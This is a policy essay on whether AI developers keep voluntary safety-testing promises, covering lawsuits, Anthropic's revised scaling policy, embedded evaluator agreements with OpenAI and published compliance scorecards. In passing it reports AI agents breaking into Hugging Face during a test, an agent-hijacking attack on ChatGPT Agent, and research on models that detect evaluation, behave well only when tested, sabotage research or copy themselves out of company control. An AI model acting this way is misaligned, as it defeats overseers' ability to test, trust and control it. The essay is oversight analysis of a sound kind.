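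California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a developer can no longer assume its economic importance will keep its home state from suing it. The state stands to lose a lot by driving AI companies away. An August report found that it had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money had helped turn a large state budget deficit into a surplus.

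Private groups are suing under the same law. Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a court to halt the companies' development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. If they can show this, developers will face a threat that doesn't depend on the attorney general's priorities.

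### Mandatory review

The proposed American AI Security Act would replace promises with mandatory review. In the signalling model, this removes the opportunist's option of saying nothing. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a testing cost of 120, an opportunist with an AI model worth releasing would test it, because it would lose less by testing than by breaking the law. Every model would then go through testing, but outsiders would not learn which developers were committed.

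Mandatory review would still need enforcement. With the same numbers, the opportunist would skip the tests if the detection probability were below 0.48. But an unapproved release is easier to notice than a skipped internal test, so the detection probability should be higher than under a voluntary system.

The main argument for promises over mandatory review is Karnofsky's point about experimentation. The science of testing is young, and a law that required the wrong tests could waste effort and be slow to change. This argument weakens as companies and government institutes gain experience, and it never supported relying on promises permanently.

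### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first detailed if-then commitments, is the hardest case for the view that promises bind over time. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause when its safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

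Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped on its own while others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence over the technology. It also argued that governments had been slow to act and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. These reasons are a problem for the view that promises gain force over time, because its supporters had expected rivals and governments to make the pledge easier to keep.

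Critics reply that the new condition removes the promise when it is most needed. A company with a comfortable lead can easily pause, so its promise to do so means little. A company with a rival close behind is under the most pressure to release a model before the safeguards are ready, and the new policy lets it continue. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

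The change seems to have done Anthropic very little harm apart from criticism. SB 53 was already in force, but it only required the company to publish and justify the new policy. Anthropic's share offering nine months later suggests that investors did not abandon the company. The offering might have raised more if Anthropic had kept the pledge, but it might also have raised less, since some investors presumably preferred a company that would not stop while its rivals carried on.

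In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the pledge openly. An opportunist that expected to get away with breaking the pledge would have left it in place and kept getting credit for it. Anthropic may have withdrawn it because it thought breaking it would have serious consequences, and if so, the pledge had some force. Once SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, any developer had more reason to remove terms it might not be able to keep. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic gave different reasons.

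There is also a case for conditional promises. In the model by Han and colleagues, the successful enforcers take precautions only if their rivals promise to do the same, and a company that was always careful would lose the race to a reckless one. But Anthropic's reported condition depends on how far ahead the company is. Rivals cannot meet that condition by promising precautions of their own, so it gives them less reason to promise precautions than the enforcers' condition does.

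In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by six weeks, even though its policy no longer contained the old pledge. The company was evidently still willing to accept some delay, but nobody could have relied on that in February. A legal notice period would make such promises more dependable. If a developer had to announce any weakening of its framework six months before the change took effect, it could not respond to a competitor's better model by dropping a test a week later.

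## The verification view: what lets outsiders see that a test was done

A developer that has tested a model should have evidence of it, such as results, logs or an outside tester who can confirm what happened. People who hold the verification view think outsiders should go by this evidence, whoever made the promise. Outsiders have good reason to believe an opportunist that can prove it tested a model, but not a sincere company that can't.

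In the signalling model, better evidence makes detection more likely. A promise is still useful because outsiders learn from it which evidence to ask for. But the developer usually owns the evidence and decides who sees it.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that is easiest to fake and ends with the hardest.

| Evidence | What an opportunist would have to do to fake it | What it could still hide |
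|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement that it tested | Write a sentence | That no test took place |
| A system card | Invent results or select the good ones | Bad results, half-hearted tests and which version it tested |
| The name of an outside tester | Hope that the tester doesn't deny it | How long the tester had, what it received and what it found |
| The tester's own report | Mislead the tester or win its co-operation | Anything the tester never saw or agreed not to mention |
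| Published terms of access | Break the terms without the tester objecting | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| The tester's right to publish unfavourable findings | Press the tester not to use the right | Problems the tester had no time or access to find |

The order is only rough, because the kinds of evidence depend on one another. The right to publish bad results is of little use to a tester that was given no access. Outsiders can also learn more from a detailed system card than from a vague report by someone else, especially since anyone can repeat some of the card's tests once the model is on sale. But they can't repeat tests on a version without safeguards or see which results the developer left out.

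A company can name its outside testers without committing to publish everything they find. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said it had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, which helps with the problem of testing one version and releasing another. But it reports their findings only "where possible and relevant", and presumably decides for itself what is relevant.

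OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test more fully. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its experts combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. An attacker who did this could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI made this public, so it evidently doesn't hide every embarrassing result.

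The centre used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked a version that OpenAI had already released. Someone told only that the centre had "early access" could easily have assumed that the attack came before release.

When a tester writes its own report, the developer doesn't get to choose what the report mentions, unless the tester has agreed to that in a contract. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different disclosure norms because their interests differ.

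Even an excellent outside report may not show whether the developer kept its promise. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams examined GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, and that such teams apply their own methods. Their work covered the model itself, so they would have needed OpenAI's records to find out whether its own staff had run the tests it promised.

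### What outsiders can infer from silence

Outsiders can also learn something when a developer publishes no evidence. The economists Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each studied sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it, but cannot fake the proof. They concluded that buyers should treat a silent seller as if it had the worst product.

Suppose every developer tests its model and gets a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each can either publish its score, which outsiders can verify, or stay silent, and each wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all developers stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. The average among those still silent would then be 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The same thing would happen at 12.5 and at every lower level,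 until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish.

If this held for AI, outsiders would hardly need promises. They could treat any model without verified results as if it had failed its tests, including one whose developer had skipped them.

The argument requires proof, and a developer's self-published score is not proof. It also assumes that developers with good results are free to publish them, but they sometimes have a real reason not to, because test details can help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

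Suppose that a share p of developers have genuine secrets that prevent them from publishing, whatever their score, and that outsiders can't tell which ones they are. A developer that is free to publish then does so only if its score is above 100 × √p/(1 + √p). If p is a quarter, the cut-off is 33. Half of the silent developers cannot publish, and their scores average 50. The other half are hiding scores below 33, which average about 17. Outsiders therefore assume that every silent developer scored 33, which helps a developer that scored 5 and hurts one that scored 90 but cannot publish.

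If p is only 4%, the cut-off falls to about 17, and four out of five silent developers are hiding a low score. Committed developers therefore benefit from keeping the list of acceptable excuses short.

Unclear standards also weaken the inference. Outsiders can notice a missing result only if they know which results to expect, and there is no agreed list of tests or pass marks. The American government had not published its own testing framework by September 2026. A developer can also repeat a test and publish only the best run. A model with a 50% chance of passing each run would pass at least one of five independent runs about 97% of the time.

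Questionnaires make it slightly easier for outsiders to see whether a test was done. The Future of Life Institute's form lets companies say that they commissioned no outside testing before release. If a company leaves such a question blank, outsiders can see that it didn't answer.

### Dangers before release

All this evidence might be about tests that happen too late. METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing a model just before release is too late to guard against some of the worst dangers.

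Tests before sale suit cars, toys and medicines because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal and misuse it, or employees could misuse it themselves. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, possibly during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

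METR compared such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment. It also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers, but as long as it keeps the weights, somebody can steal them.

METR thought testing before release was necessary but insufficient. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models would be able to do, and secure and monitor the models they already had. It asked for published policies on these matters and better protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could learn whether companies were following the policies.

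The Hugging Face break-in eighteen months later fits METR's argument well, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. A promise to test before release would not have prevented it. Such a promise also doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, as OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed doing.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, says that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises a test could pass it by behaving well during the test, but the records of its training are harder for it to manipulate.

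Outside testers have mostly worked with a finished model through the same kind of access that customers have, which doesn't let them see training records or how the company uses the model internally. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might be able to see these.

### What embedded evaluators say they need

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on 18 September 2026 that set out five minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

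- Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- Variety. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Openness. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
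- Protection. A company should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings by suing them or cutting off their money.
- Access. Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

The letter says little about how often evaluators should report or what they should look at first. GovAI, an Oxford-founded research centre, addressed both questions three days later in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disputes. It also recommends that evaluators begin with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

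GovAI also responds to the concern that deep access is a security risk. It argues that embedding evaluators in a company can give them more access under stronger controls, presumably because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material out.

Apollo Research wants outside assessments of whole training runs to become standard. Assessors would look at intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards the developer used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. That response is especially useful for judging a promise because it is evidence of the company's conduct, which a good final score can't replace. Apollo also insists on being able to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. It calls this "meta-transparency".

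These proposals come partly from people who would do the evaluations. The letter's signatories include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who both signed in a personal capacity. But most of the conditions restrict what evaluators may do or accept, so self-interest doesn't explain them very well.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators shortly before the letter appeared. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would let outsiders, including METR, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and judge the alignment of its models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems,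 according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job.

Apollo Research is to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It will also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of another METR assessment of the monitoring systems.

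Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help OpenAI's researchers watch training runs and fix faults.

Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. The table lists these terms beside the conditions that the Forum's letter and GovAI proposed two months earlier.

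| | Proposed in September | Apollo's terms | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whatever senior staff see when they assess similar risks | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
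| Staff interviews | One to one with relevant staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Temporary, and for a short list of reasons | Confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, at least quarterly | Two reports | A report on released models only |

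These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, though it says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

METR also got less than it asked for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Mother Jones, an American magazine, quotes METR as saying in October that investigators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

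The time allowed is a clearer improvement. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people will have about 480 working days if they work full time for four months.

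The restrictions on publication matter most to people outside the company. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a right to request redaction of "non-public information" could cover almost any evidence. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and METR's argument for looking inside companies was largely about such models. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will have to trust that committee to act on it.

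Apollo's interview rules could prevent it from publishing what employees are best placed to reveal. If an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a promised test, Apollo may publish this only when OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

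If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, however, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce can likewise report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Outsiders can then see where OpenAI chose to be silent, which restores part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. They should still be careful about assuming the worst, because OpenAI may be withholding information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty rather than to hide a bad result.

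Either a committed developer or an opportunist might have asked for most of these restrictions. Security screening has an obvious innocent purpose, and any company would be nervous about letting outsiders read its internal messages. An opportunist would have had more reason to resist the clause that stops OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and would not have wanted evaluators to publish a list of what it refused them. OpenAI's acceptance of these terms is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the number of evaluators it invited.

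### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thought such conversations were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who cannot read Slack and can speak only to approved staff has less access than an ordinary employee.

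Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that OpenAI could not call an investigation independent while having the final say over much of it. The magazine also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. The Forum's letter had asked for several evaluators with different expertise, so there is nothing wrong with giving them different subjects. Different levels of access are more worrying, since a company could give the least access where it had the most to hide.

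It is also unclear whether Goodfire is independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. If Goodfire has significant business with OpenAI, it does not meet the Forum's condition of independence, however useful its work may be. But The Information reported that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so it has shown some willingness to give up money to stay separate. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace costs but pays it nothing else.

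Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider could read every report from this first phase and still not know whether OpenAI ran its promised tests before releasing a particular model. Transluce's planned assessment in 2027 comes closest, because it would include information on how OpenAI uses test results to make release decisions.

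OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

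The reply is reasonable as an account of a pilot. METR, Transluce and the others could hardly have started with full access, and Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step with credible partners. But Altman did not mention a gradual start in his pledge. OpenAI instead said the agreements supported a different promise, its commitments under the White House Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspected that the company was retreating from it. The Accord, whose signatories later agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December, commits OpenAI to much less, so the company could come close to keeping it while falling far short of Altman's pledge.

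The evaluators also had to decide whether to accept less than their profession had called for. Transluce's chief executive had signed the Forum's letter two months before his organisation agreed to OpenAI's terms. An evaluator that takes part may learn something important that nobody outside would otherwise know. But it also lends the company its name, and many people will read that four respected organisations are inside OpenAI without reading the terms. Transluce's decision to publish its terms in advance reduces this problem mainly for careful readers.

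### The dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to speak to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three employees may have made others less willing. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment, around the beginning of October 2026, between the pledge and the agreements. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

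OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described in public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They did not say what information was involved.

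The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

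Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported.

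Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw it. If the researchers did pass on material they had no right to share, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, since it could not safely give evaluators access without confidentiality rules.

The effect on other employees could be much the same under either account. Wang wrote that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees who do not know what their former colleagues did wrong will probably be very cautious with outsiders. That would make interviews with approved staff less informative, even if nobody at OpenAI intended this. The protections against company retaliation requested in the Forum's letter cover evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

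The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not, and METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI announced in November. In October, OpenAI had said that it agreed with the researchers' letter on the need to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

The three were still unhappy with the result. They said the structure of the November agreements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised them employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

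### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did. The main public result by November 2026 was a METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its own models. According to NPR, the report increased concern that leading companies were approaching AI that could build more powerful AI by itself, and led some people to call for new regulation.

The report suggests that METR can publish findings about Anthropic that are uncomfortable for the company. It also covers the company's internal work, which a test of a finished model would not reveal. But NPR cites the report as an example of what outside evaluators had already achieved, and a report on one subject doesn't establish that anyone had employee-level access.

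Amodei's pledge was also wider than this because it included checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety commitments, a kind of check that Mowshowitz found missing from OpenAI's agreements. An evaluator would need to compare Anthropic's policy with its records for a particular model, including the dates of the tests, the version its staff tested and the results available when the company decided to release the model.

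## Whether companies have tested as they promised

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that would show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, so researchers have mostly scored what companies publish about their testing. This makes it hard to judge companies that publish little.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase described. The study ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis, and collected no evidence published after 2024.

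The average score was 52%, according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17%. (It would be 23% if Palantir had earned the full marks that the paper's tables give it, but the text puts Palantir at zero.)

The scores for testing were also low. The first three rows below make up the red-teaming commitment, and the last comes from the public-reporting commitment.

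| What the company's documents had to show | Companies with a point, out of 16 | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming for every risk that the commitment names | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Results of safety evaluations | 5 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |

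The companies' average score for red-teaming was 35%. Anthropic and OpenAI got full marks, while Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero. By contrast, all sixteen companies had published information about what their models could do, which helps to sell the models.

A company that scored zero for red-teaming may still have kept its promise by testing thoroughly in private, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Seven of the sixteen companies (44%) had public evidence of internal red-teaming. That would be the result if only those seven had tested their models and all seven had said so. The result would be much the same if nine in ten companies had tested and half of those had published the evidence. In that case, about four in five of the companies that scored zero would have tested their models.

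A company could also earn a point without testing thoroughly, because the commitments don't say how much red-teaming is enough and Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting what they considered a minimum standard. OpenAI reportedly rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o but got full marks for red-teaming at the end of that year. According to Transformer, a whistleblower said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

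Some companies also scored well because a commitment hardly applied to them. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but many of the companies had no models that produced either.

The scoring involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. If the two had awarded points at random, at about the same overall rate, they would have agreed on roughly half. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only one indicator out of 30, so it means very little. The scorers' judgement is much less likely to explain the difference between full marks and zero for red-teaming.

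Several companies judged their own compliance more favourably than the researchers did. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that these covered its AI systems. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments, although the page doesn't show that those actions were sufficient.

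### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% overall, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. For red-teaming alone, the averages were 57% and 21%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The data don't strongly support the conclusion that the most committed companies signed first. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safe development of advanced AI. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member and scored 37%, below the average for the later group. The early signatories' higher average score is therefore due entirely to the six forum members.

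Joining the forum might help companies keep their promises, since the forum publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members are also the companies most likely to have large AI models to test and specialist staff to test them. Some later signatories mostly don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues thought that some of the commitments made little sense for them. A low score for such a company is therefore weak evidence about its sincerity.

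Wealth doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Apple came last despite being one of the richest companies in the world. Apple had also signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

### The frameworks due by the summit in France

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are easier to check, because each company had to publish a document by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies that had done so. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later.

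Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. (The researchers put IBM and Samsung in neither group.) These six are much better evidence of broken promises than a zero in the White House study, because a signatory has not kept a promise to publish a framework if nobody can find one.

The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, then rated the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

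These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The researchers call it aspirational and accept that AI companies have had much less time to develop such practices than airlines or power station operators. However, a company that copied the best provision any of its peers had written for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

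Many of the gaps in the companies' frameworks affect testing. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, and none sets out a process for finding others. Cohere explicitly excludes the danger of models acting or copying themselves without human control, because it considers research into it immature. A company can therefore keep its promises in full without testing for a danger that its next model poses.

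Companies can also decide for themselves how to respond to a bad result. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice if staff had skipped a test.

SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

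The ratings measure how much a company has promised, not whether it has kept those promises. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell it apart from a careless one without an independent audit.

### xAI and Grok 4

xAI published its final framework in August 2025, about six months after the deadline. Stelling and colleagues report that an earlier draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released a model called Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final version, which came out a month later, no longer contained them.

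xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. In xAI's defence, only the draft existed when Grok 4 came out, and companies write drafts so that they can change them. It may have removed the thresholds because it decided that the tests were a poor measure of real danger. But the order of events is what one would expect from a company that changes its limits when a model exceeds them, and a published explanation would have helped outsiders tell the difference.

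Somebody had evidently tested Grok 4, since there were results to compare with the thresholds. The case therefore casts more doubt on xAI's promises to publish and to respect a limit than on its promise to test.

### What companies promised Britain

A dispute in Britain in 2024 was harder to judge because nobody could produce the text of the promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Journalists reported that the companies had agreed to deepen the access they already gave the taskforce that became UK AISI.

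The following year, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them first. It cited four people close to the matter. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also before the institute had tested them. Many people concluded that the companies had broken their word.

Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said Anthropic was working with the British institute on how to do it. Neither man denied in these remarks that there had been an agreement.

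The Bletchley statement doesn't oblige any company to give the institute a model before release. The companies may have made a firmer promise in private, and people working in AI policy remembered hearing that they had. There were also second-hand claims that more companies were sharing unreleased models than Politico had reported, but outsiders couldn't check these claims or the reports of a private promise.

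The evidence therefore doesn't show that the companies broke a written promise. They did let the public keep believing they had promised more, and they benefited from that belief. But to correct it, they would have had to contradict the prime minister while still negotiating with his officials, so their silence isn't good evidence of bad faith.

The UK AI Security Institute's later publications don't establish whether companies tested their models as promised. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute began evaluating advanced systems in November 2023, but an evaluation could take place before or after a model's release.

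### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The area closest to promises of testing is risk assessment, where the experts considered the assessments companies had carried out, not what they had said they would do. This area covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, trials with human volunteers, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws.

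The table shows the results, where an overall score of 4.0 is an A. It also shows which companies signed the Seoul commitments and which answered the institute's questionnaire.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Signed at Seoul | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes, as Google | Yes |
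| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes, as Zhipu | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

The four companies that didn't answer are also the bottom four. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that can explain only a small part of the difference. The experts also had less evidence about these companies, so a poor grade may mean that a company was careless or only that it was secretive.

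Mistral objected that the assessment didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection might be fair for some of the indicators, but it is weak for testing before release, because a company cannot recall a model from people who have already downloaded it.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests than its rivals and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The month the Index came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The experts could not have known this when they graded the company, but a good grade for the range of a company's tests is evidently a poor guide to whether it can run them safely.

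Even when a company lists many outside testers, the public may not get to read what they found. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but they needed approval to publish work they had done before release. OpenAI also had the final say on what its system cards reported. The outside testers finished only after OpenAI's own staff had begun using the model widely, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use.

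The Index describes companies' public commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This finding supports the sceptics less than its wording might suggest, because it compares what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety with how their companies do business and which laws they back. It doesn't compare the tests companies promised with the tests they ran.

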